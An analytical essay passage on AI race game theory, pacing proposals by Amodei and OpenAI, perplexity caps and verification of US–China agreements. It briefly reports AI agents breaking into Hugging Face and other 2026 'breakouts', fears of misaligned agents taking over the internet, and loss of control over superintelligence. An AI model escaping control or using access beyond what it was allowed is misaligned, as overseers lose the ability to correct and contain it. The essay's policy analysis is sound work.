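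*The Manhattan Trap* accepts both beliefs for the sake of argument. If the first were false, losing the race would be tolerable, and if the second were false, rivals might have no motive to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same beliefs make a race extremely dangerous, because a state would have to survive three threats in turn.

The first threat is war. A nuclear-armed rival might launch a preventive attack on American data centres, perhaps a limited one that it hoped would not start a nuclear war. Rivals that had not grasped what superintelligence could do would have no reason to attack, but they would not be racing either, so America would have no need to race. Hiding the project would also prevent an attack, but the electricity, chips and researchers involved make that unlikely to work. A rival might also choose not to attack because it thought it could win, but that would require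 a very close race, with no spare time for safety. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

Even if America avoided war, it could lose control of the AI it built. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped their control. A decisive advantage would also require a sudden jump in capability, which would make losing control more likely. Methods that controlled one model might fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

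The last threat is that Americans who want to win the race to protect liberal democracy could lose that democracy if they win. A few people in command of a system stronger than every foreign army would also be stronger than Congress, the courts and their own country's soldiers. They would have built it quickly and in secret, without asking the public.

These are good reasons to think that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit, but they don't show which game the two states are playing. A decisive advantage increases both the prize (A − B in the RAND model) and the danger (c). In that model, restraint becomes attractive only if the danger grows more than the expected gain from racing alone. Katzke and Futerman make a plausible case that it does, but they don't try to measure either quantity.

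They admit that a rational state might still race. In their example, America thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would be as bad for America as losing control of its own. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. But if talks with China reduced the 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back, because that would be safer for it.

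### How much trust is enough

A state in a trust dilemma can have good reason to hold back without being certain that its rival will too. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone is worth 2, a mutual race is worth 1, and being left behind is worth 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, concludes that the worse a race would be, the less reliable the checks on compliance need to be.

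The principle is right, but the one-in-nine figure comes from invented payoffs. In the RAND model, the confidence each country needs is

(0.5 − x)(A − B) ÷ c.

With a shared cost of 4, as in the second table, holding back makes sense for each country only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will too. If the cost were 12, 25% would be enough. American and Chinese officials might reach 25% with spy satellites and some goodwill, but 75% would be a lot to ask of two governments that suspect each other of cheating. A trust dilemma with a low shared cost can therefore be almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

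### Whether a leader would rather win alone

*The Manhattan Trap*'s most doubtful claim is that a state would prefer joint restraint to winning alone. Officials in a country with a long lead might answer that much of the danger comes from having a competitor close behind. If China held back, America could take its time over safety and still finish first. Some leaders also want more than survival, and a president who valued supremacy for its own sake, or who hoped mainly for enormous economic growth, would not fit the argument's second belief.

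One reply, suggested by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, is that China would hold back only as long as it believed America was doing the same. Once it discovered the American project, it would race or attack, so America could not count on having time to proceed slowly. Even without a competitor, a sudden jump in capability would be hard to control, and the people in charge of the resulting AI would have just as much power at home. This argument is persuasive if the rival would notice early enough to react, but less so if the leader expects to finish within a few months of starting and has good reason to think nobody will notice.

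One state with such preferences is enough to start a race. If America has the payoffs in the first table and China has those in the second, America will race whatever China does. China, knowing this, will race too, although it would have preferred that both hold back. The RAND model assumes that both countries see the same danger, and Abraham and colleagues list this among its limitations.

### A model with a leader and a laggard

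Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a model in which one state can be ahead of the other. Each state either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. Their model has four variables:

- **Capability gap (Δ).** How far the leader is ahead, starting from 0 for equal states.
- **Winner's advantage (W).** How much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, from 0 to 1. At 1, the winner takes everything.
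- **Cost of uncontrolled AI (C).** How bad a catastrophe would be for each state, compared with a safe win worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- **Uncertainty (σ).** How unpredictable the result of the race is.

One of the two states always builds superintelligence. Its AI is safe if that state paused, but if it raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely.

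When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If σ is 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, so racing alone would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 82% for a state evenly matched with its rival.

Now suppose that the winner takes everything and that both states think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good, so W is 1 and C is 3. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. The risk of catastrophe reduces the average value of winning by racing to 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.4. A state whose rival pauses therefore expects 0.82 × 0.4, or about 0.33, from racing, so it would rather pause too. But if its rival races, it expects −0.03 from racing and −0.19 from pausing, so it races, which puts the two states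 in a trust dilemma.

The result changes if one state has a lead of 0.2. If both pause, the laggard has only a 12% chance of winning, worth 0.12. Racing alone raises its chance to 38%, worth 0.15, so it races. The leader still prefers to pause, because it expects 0.45 by pausing and 0.30 by racing. The laggard therefore races alone, and the chance of catastrophe is 38% of 15%, or nearly 6%.

The next table applies the same formulas to other values of C.

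| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Trust dilemma | Laggard races alone |
| 5 | Trust dilemma | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

For equal states, the trust dilemma begins when C is about 1.6. When C is above about 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced. With a gap of 0.2 between the states, the leader always pauses once C passes 1.4, but the laggard joins it only once C passes 3.6.

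These results partly support people who want a large lead, since a leader that is well ahead can pause even while its rival races. But the laggard is also more tempted to rush when the leader is cautious. At a gap of 0.4, the laggard might still race, but it would win less than 8% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe would be only about 1%. A leader is therefore safer when the gap is so wide that a reckless rival is unlikely to overtake it, and a lead of a few months may not be enough.

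### What would bring the states closer to a pause

A smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can sustain a joint pause when C is as low as 0.8, and if C is above 5.9, each will pause whatever the other does. Offers to share the benefits of AI would therefore help, as would good evidence that the winner could not dominate the loser.

More uncertainty has an even larger effect. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the point at which equal states pause regardless from 8.9 to 2.2. In the model, σ measures how much luck affects who wins. When it is high, cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but one state always wins in their formulas. A government that doubted superintelligence was possible might behave differently, for example by neglecting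 both the race and the safety work.

In this model, a higher risk of catastrophe makes an agreement to pause more attractive but pausing alone much less attractive, because a state that takes more risk also moves faster. If racing carried a 30% risk instead of 15%, equal states could sustain a joint pause when C was only about 0.6, but neither would pause alone until C passed 21.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see a catastrophe as worse, which would bring a pause closer. They cite open letters by researchers, the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence supports their conclusion only weakly. People may worry more only because they think a catastrophe is more likely, which would not change C, the model's measure of how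 bad a catastrophe would be compared with winning. The decision also rests with national leaders, and in September 2026 President Trump was still saying that winning would help deal with AI's risks. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which produced the polling and has called for a ban on superintelligence.

### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In the model, the size of a catastrophe does not affect whether developers race, as long as it would hurt them all equally.

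Two developers are close to deploying AGI. It would be worth V to whoever deploys it first, and deploying it costs I. It works with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each developer D. If the winner takes everything, the two developers can expect:

- the one that deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the one that waits: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them to decide whether to deploy first. The developer prefers to deploy whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

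For instance, suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of working, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each side. Deploying is worth the risk only if V is above 37.5, but going first is better than letting the rival go first if V is above 12.5. If V is 30, a developer that deploys expects to lose 6, and one that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 20, so it deploys. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", because developers in it go ahead even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the range would run from 12.5 to 262.5.

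Under nuclear deterrence, a country that doesn't launch a first strike can normally expect to survive, so the prospect of nuclear war gives it a reason not to launch. In Tan's model, a developer that declines to deploy AGI doesn't have this protection, because its rival deploys instead.

If a developer thinks it is more careful than its rival, the danger no longer cancels out and instead encourages it to race. In the same example, a developer that believed its AI was 5 percentage points more likely to work than its rival's would deploy at a value of 6.25 instead of 12.5. If it believed the difference was 10 points, it would deploy an AI worth nothing, just to stop the rival from deploying a worse one. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and thinks it helps explain why Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all justify building what they warn about. This incentive rests on the third premise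 of the case for going first, that others would build the technology less safely. The more a developer with this belief fears extinction, the stronger its incentive to race, even if it is wrong about being more careful.

Tan would rather change the payoffs than ask for voluntary pauses. If the loser in the example were guaranteed 40% of the AI's value, neither side would rush to deploy until V reached 62.5, the point at which deployment is good for the two of them together. A country bent on dominance would be unlikely to offer nearly that much. A regulator could also demand a deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. Smaller deposits would help, but removing the suicide region completely would require a deposit of twice D, which Tan concedes is impossible if D is the end of civilisation.

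### The assumption that separates the two papers

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state can make catastrophe less likely by holding back, whereas Tan assumes that it can't because its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway.

Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, with two equal states and σ at 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to about 12%. If the other is already racing, pausing lowers the chance only from 15% to about 12%. Each state therefore has a strong reason to keep a joint pause going but only a weak one to be the first to leave a race. That weak reason disappears in Tan's model. It also disappears in the RAND model once one country has accelerated, because both then incur c whatever the other does, so a mutual race remains a Nash equilibrium there however large c is.

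Tan says the main difference from the RAND report is timing. The countries in the RAND report choose whether to race before a race has begun, while Tan's developers are already racing and assume the other side will go ahead. The American and Chinese governments look closer to the countries in the RAND report, since China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The leading companies, which are only months apart and often release new models, look more like Tan's developers.

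Even for them, the assumption is strong. A rival that is six months behind can't deploy an equivalent system tomorrow, so a leader that waits gains time for safety work. Tan accepts this, writing that a leader with reliable proof that its rival is far from ready could judge deployment on its merits. The cancellation therefore applies mainly to the last stage of a close race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no opponent is certain to race and that a state's own restraint makes its rival's restraint more likely, so they decline to say whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to do so.

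The two models predict different reactions to a serious but survivable AI accident. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such an accident would move governments towards a pause if it made them fear a catastrophe more. Tan expects it to change little unless it leads to new rules on liability or sharing, and it could even speed up developers that trust themselves more than their rivals. OpenAI's pauses after the breakouts of 2026 don't show which model is right, because the company faced possible losses of its own, and private losses also deter developers in Tan's model.

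If Tan is right about the final stage, efforts to convince officials that superintelligence is dangerous will do the most good early, while both sides can still choose not to start.

### What policymakers have to estimate

Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. They say it depends on how both governments judge the benefit of being first and the shared downsides of acceleration. A government would also need to know how much acceleration would improve its chances of being first. If cutting corners gained it little because rivals soon copied its work, the temptation to race would be small even if the benefit of being first were large.

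Two more estimates matter once countries can choose again and again. These are how soon AGI is likely to arrive, and what each pace of development earns in the meantime. In the repeated version of the RAND model, AGI arrives in any given round with probability q. Let r be how much more a country earns in a round without AGI by keeping to the ordinary pace than by racing alone. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable when

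q/(1 − q) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < r.

With the figures in the second table, the part in square brackets is 3 − 4 = −1, so fear of the shared cost favours restraint. But faster development probably earns more money along the way, since AI companies depend on selling their newest models. If faster development earned an extra 0.5 a round, r would be −0.5. Restraint would then be stable if AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in each round, but not if it had a 10% chance, because the profits would outweigh a danger that seemed distant. So commercial rivalry can keep two countries racing even when both would rather hold back at the end.

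Restraint can also be easier when AGI is far off. If two countries benefit more from steady joint development than from a permanent race, and each can punish cheating by racing from then on, a country that cheats stands to lose those greater benefits for a long time. This deters cheating only if the countries can detect it.

These quantities are all hard to measure, and officials and companies may have reasons to misstate them. An agency that wants a bigger budget gains by exaggerating the benefit of being first, and a company that wants less regulation gains by playing down the shared harm. Even if each government privately concludes that racing is too dangerous, it will race out of fear unless it believes the other has reached the same conclusion.

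The choice between racing and holding back also changes over time, even if the prize and the danger stay the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader six months ahead of a follower that initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops alone, the follower has less and less to learn as it closes the gap, so it takes 12 months to catch up. A leader can therefore hold back alone for longer than its lead suggests, but not indefinitely.

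If both sides pause, both gain, because they avoid the danger and expense of racing without changing who is ahead. But each is tempted to advance in secret, and the temptation grows over time. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheater could advance. After two years, the follower could catch up in less than six months, leaving the leader much less time to notice and respond. In Gan's main example, the pause is sustainable for about 19 months.

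## Agreements to slow down, and what going alone does to them

Two governments in a trust dilemma would both hold back if each were confident that the other would too. An agreement could give them that confidence, and companies that say they can't slow down alone need a similar assurance. By December 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had each proposed limits on AI progress, six companies had signed commitments at the White House, and the United States and China had begun to talk.

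### What an agreement needs

An agreement to slow down needs a limit that the parties can measure, such as the size of a training run or a model's score on a test, and a way to check that everyone keeps to it. It also needs to deter cheating. For example, the other parties might respond to a violation by resuming at full speed or cutting off the cheater's supply of chips.

All three are harder to agree on if one party suspects another of planning to dominate it. Suppose America is six months ahead of China. If both halve their speed, China will need twelve months instead of six to reach the point where America is now. If both instead accept a fixed ceiling at America's current level, China will catch up and the lead will disappear. Two countries that expected to live alongside each other could compromise. But if either thinks a lead could become permanent dominance, the choice of limit will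 seem to decide which country dominates.

Checking compliance raises the same problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Inspectors who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model will also learn where it is, how its owner protects it and perhaps what methods it uses. A country that fears sabotage has good reason to keep them out.

The threat to resume racing deters a cheater only if the others could still catch up. A cheater that expected a decisive advantage would hope to be beyond punishment by the time anyone reacted, so the others would have to detect the cheating early. Signing the agreement would not prove good intentions, because a government that secretly planned to win would also want its rivals to slow down.

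### Amodei's plan for pacing

In 2024 Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to outrun its adversaries. But in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. He had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

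Amodei changed his mind because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

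His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuous access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei's precedent is the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
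2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, since some forms of coordination raise legal problems. (Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back what they produce.)
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

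Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, along with a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement and measures to pace frontier development more generally.

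One form of speed limit would be a waiting period. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Amodei suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. If a new generation of models takes four months to build, a 30-day wait stretches the cycle to five months. If AI shortens the cycle to one month, the same wait doubles it. A fixed wait would therefore slow development much more during an intelligence explosion than when progress is slow. Companies could still use their older models for research in the meantime, and outsiders would need access inside the company to know when training had finished.

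Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic, which had not paused in August, also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Because it did this alone, the delay is some evidence that Amodei means what he says. But one six-week delay is far short of the year or two he hopes to gain.

### Racing to the top and staying ahead of China

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". In the November essay he says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

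The same essay that denies Anthropic is trying to beat careless companies also rejects a halt to AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". These positions are compatible because they concern different rivals. But if someone is going to build advanced AI and it must not be an authoritarian state, a democracy has to build it first. Amodei no longer uses the argument for going first as a reason for his company to rush, but he keeps part of it for an alliance of democracies.

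Amodei's third step makes this plan less unilateral than his 2024 version, since he now wants to coordinate with China on safety before the contest is over. He also wants America to keep its export controls in place. To Beijing, that combination may look like a request to slow down while staying permanently behind. Chinese commentators had already accused Americans of using AI governance to preserve their lead. Whether the two aims are compatible depends on what China could gain by agreeing. Reducing the risk of catastrophe for both countries might be enough if China's leaders feared catastrophe as much as Amodei does. If they mostly feared containment, they would also want some easing of the chip controls.

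Amodei also admits a tension within the company strategy, since a race to the top works best for the company in front, but being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, and points out that by Amodei's account a company can set an example from second place.

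This is a serious objection, because if setting an example works from second place, Anthropic needs some other reason to stay first. Amodei answers that it works less powerfully from there, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't. The recruiting story shows that rivals copy practices that help them hire, but it is weaker evidence that they would copy a delay, which loses them customers.

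### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while continuing to build smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also argued cautious laboratories would fall behind without shared rules.

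As a yardstick they favoured perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it does on text it has not seen before. If p is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

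Suppose a model gives the next four pieces of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as someone choasing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

Perplexity is attractive as a limit because it is a single number that developers can calculate before they turn the raw model into a product. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss, as well as more chips. OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity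 As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the graph might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but thought that loss had three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's own models and their scores on Anthropic's benchmark index. Faisal gives the figures:

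| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

Kaplan's next objection is that companies could easily cheat. A company under a limit would want its model to score badly, unlike on most benchmarks, and could change the training so that the loss rose while the model stayed just as capable. His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

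Outside researchers have tried to estimate how much a limit would still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as at the frontier overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be substantial, but companies that could improve their models only through reinforcement learning would put far more effort into it, so the slowdown might be smaller.

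In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also warn that companies under a cap would go on discovering better algorithms without using them in their largest models. A thief could take these discoveries, or a company that abandoned the agreement could use them all at once and very quickly make up most of the lost progress. This matters especially if a developer secretly plans to dominate, because it could obey the rules for a year, save up its discoveries, and then abandon the agreement when its rivals least expected it. The three researchers would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well, but they still think the simple cap would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

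They also show how easily someone could cheat. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into pieces or trained its model for something other than predicting the next piece, because a company might also do these things for honest reasons.

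Kaplan wants to combine loss with measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would check the figures. This set would be harder to cheat than one number, but it would give companies and governments more to argue about, since a model could pass on one measure and fail on another. OpenAI had also accepted that perplexity should be used alongside other measurements, so the two companies are closer than their exchange suggests. Neither approach to measurement settles the other terms of an agreement. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

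### What governments have put in writing

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers some of the checking these proposals need. On 3 December 2026 the White House gave the six signatories until the end of the month to form the internal safety teams and hire the outside auditors they had promised. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Altman has said that a discussion of perplexity could further the accord's goals. Auditors already working inside the companies could later check a limit if the companies agreed on one. But all the signatories are American, so the accord gives Washington no information about Chinese companies.

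The most definite result between the United States and China came after a summit in September 2026, when the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei applauded the White House for the channel, which he calls a hotline. It could help with incidents like the breakouts of that summer. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Washington could say so before Beijing treated it as an attack. The channel can prevent such misunderstandings without anyone slowing down, and officials on both sides would get used to exchanging technical information that a stricter agreement would require.

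Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

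These commitments differ in how formal they are. The companies signed a text, and the American government formally announced the dialogue and the incident channel, but the guardrails and the military agreement rest on what Trump and Bessent said. Spoken promises between leaders carry some weight, since breaking one damages diplomatic relations, but the two sides can in good faith remember them differently. There is no text to show whether the military agreement covers, say, an AI that chooses targets for a missile defence system. Nothing from either meeting limits how capable a model may become.

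### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that choose how fast to advance while the safe level of capability rises over time. A disaster would hurt both. In Gan's summary, the companies can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when the companies can't see each other's capabilities.

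In an invented example, two companies agree to advance no faster than safety research allows. A company that secretly goes faster gains 4 points a month until its rival finds out. The rival then races too, and the cheater loses 20 points from the collapse of the agreement. If each company can see the other's progress and reacts after one month, the cheater loses 16 points overall. If discovery takes six months, the cheater gains 4. The agreement holds only as long as each company expects the other to notice cheating within five months.

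Because progress can be hidden, a company that keeps its word also can't easily show that it has slowed down, so its rival may go faster out of fear. A plan to dominate makes both problems worse. A company with such a plan has more to gain from each month of secrecy, and if it expects to win outright before anyone notices, it doesn't expect to suffer the loss of 20.

Secrecy helps the leader in a race but undermines an agreement to slow down, and the leading companies face both pressures. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment but published its own loss curve after OpenAI did. The two curves don't show who is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Larsen and his colleagues think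 an outside body could easily create a common set of texts on which every company could measure loss.

### Whether anyone could hide a superintelligence project

Katzke and Futerman argue that states could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence because such a project would be hard to hide. It would need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which very few factories can make, and so much electricity that its use would be visible to utilities and satellites. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about as much power as 800,000 American homes. The project would also need many skilled researchers. Their disappearance from public life might alert foreign spies, and any of the researchers could reveal the project.

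This is a good argument about the largest projects, but developers may need less computing power than outsiders have supposed. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, about 32,000 chips could do 10^26 operations in 90 days. With cooling, they might draw 45 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the power of a one-gigawatt site.

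A country could set chips aside before an agreement began. If it owned a million chips and didn't declare 3% of them, it would have 30,000 undeclared chips, nearly enough for such a training run. To rule this out, inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of the country's chips. They would also have to check what the declared chips were used for, since the same chips can run a model for customers one week and train a new one the next.

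The other gap in verification is algorithms, because satellites can't detect a better way to train a model. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a quarter each year. The 32,000 chips needed at the start would fall to 8,000 after one year and 2,000 after two, so a limit that was safe at first would gradually stop protecting anyone. Inspectors could ask to see what researchers were working on, but that would expose the knowledge that companies and governments most want to keep secret.

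But a bid for superintelligence takes more than a single training run. Researchers also need computing power for experiments and reinforcement learning, and an intelligence explosion would need enough chips to run huge numbers of AI researchers. A cheater with 3% of its country's chips would have a small fraction of the computing power it had used openly. Katzke and Futerman are therefore probably right that states could detect an all-out sprint under current methods. Their case is weaker for detecting a small project that prepares for a later sprint, and it gets weaker with each year of algorithmic progress. Their own argument makes this less of a problem, since a state that thinks a race would be disastrous can accept imperfect checks. It also suggests that governments should begin with short agreements and renew them as the technology changes, because checks that work today may not work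 in three years.

### Whether slowing down would help China

Opponents of a slowdown say it would give China the lead. Their best argument is that the checks would be one-sided. Outside evaluators can work at Anthropic, but they have no access to secret Chinese laboratories. An American slowdown would therefore be real and visible, while the United States would have to trust that China was slowing down too.

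The short lead makes this worse. Raschka put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed one. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies stayed at full speed, a three-month lead would last six months. American companies would make three months of progress in that time, so the slowdown would give them only three extra months for safety. If chip controls held China to three-quarters of its full speed, the lead would last a year and American companies would gain six extra months. To gain a full year, they would have to work at half speed for two years, and China would overtake them unless it fell below about five-eighths of full speed.

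These calculations are crude because they ignore the leaders' unreleased models and don't account for how Chinese companies that learn from American models would slow down if American progress did. Still, they suggest that Amodei can't get the year or two he wants from America's lead alone. Either export controls would have to hold China back a long way, or China would have to agree to slow down.

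Amodei replies that America has other ways to restrain China, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, and says that Amodei backs three bills on chips: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Such controls could make an American slowdown safer in the short run. They also give China more reason to suspect that pacing is part of an attempt to contain it, which could make his third step harder to achieve. A government that wanted both a safer slowdown and that third step would have to decide which controls to trade for verified restraint, and China would have to believe the offer.

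The argument about China also assumes that building advanced AI second would be worse than building it first with less preparation. This is doubtful if a narrow lead brings little power or if losing control of the AI is the greater danger.

### Whether companies should set the pace

Another criticism is that companies should not decide how fast they develop AI. They have an interest in choosing a standard that restricts their competitors more than themselves, and an agreement among today's leaders could protect them from newcomers. Such an agreement might also exclude the people who would bear most of the risk, since the public does not elect the boards of OpenAI or Anthropic and a disaster would harm more people than their shareholders.

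The companies accept part of this. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and Amodei wants legislation. He would let American states set stricter rules than the federal ones in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had complied with the law. These positions would leave outsiders some power to correct rules that the industry helped write.

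Governments depend on the companies for nearly everything they know about unreleased models, so a legislature that wrote a limit without the companies' help might choose one that had no effect. It would be more workable for companies to supply measurements, independent evaluators to check them, and a public authority to set the limit and punish violations. In America, the accord has begun to provide for the evaluators, but there is no such public authority.

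A government could also misuse that authority to get ahead, by slowing private companies while it ran a secret project of its own. Evaluators would therefore need access to government projects too, which intelligence agencies would resist.

### The call for a prohibition

Many people think pacing concedes too much. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make modern AI possible, signed it, as did political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

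Under Amodei's plan, development continues unless somebody finds a reason to slow it, whereas the statement puts the burden of proof on the developers. The statement also requires public support, so a company or government could not satisfy it just by solving the technical problem. Nobody would build superintelligence during the prohibition, so it would look less like the leader trying to freeze its advantage, and China might find it easier to accept.

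Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's leaders once took a similar view. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. By November 2026, Altman and Brockman were willing in principle never to build superintelligence, but still thought it imperative to build smarter AI.

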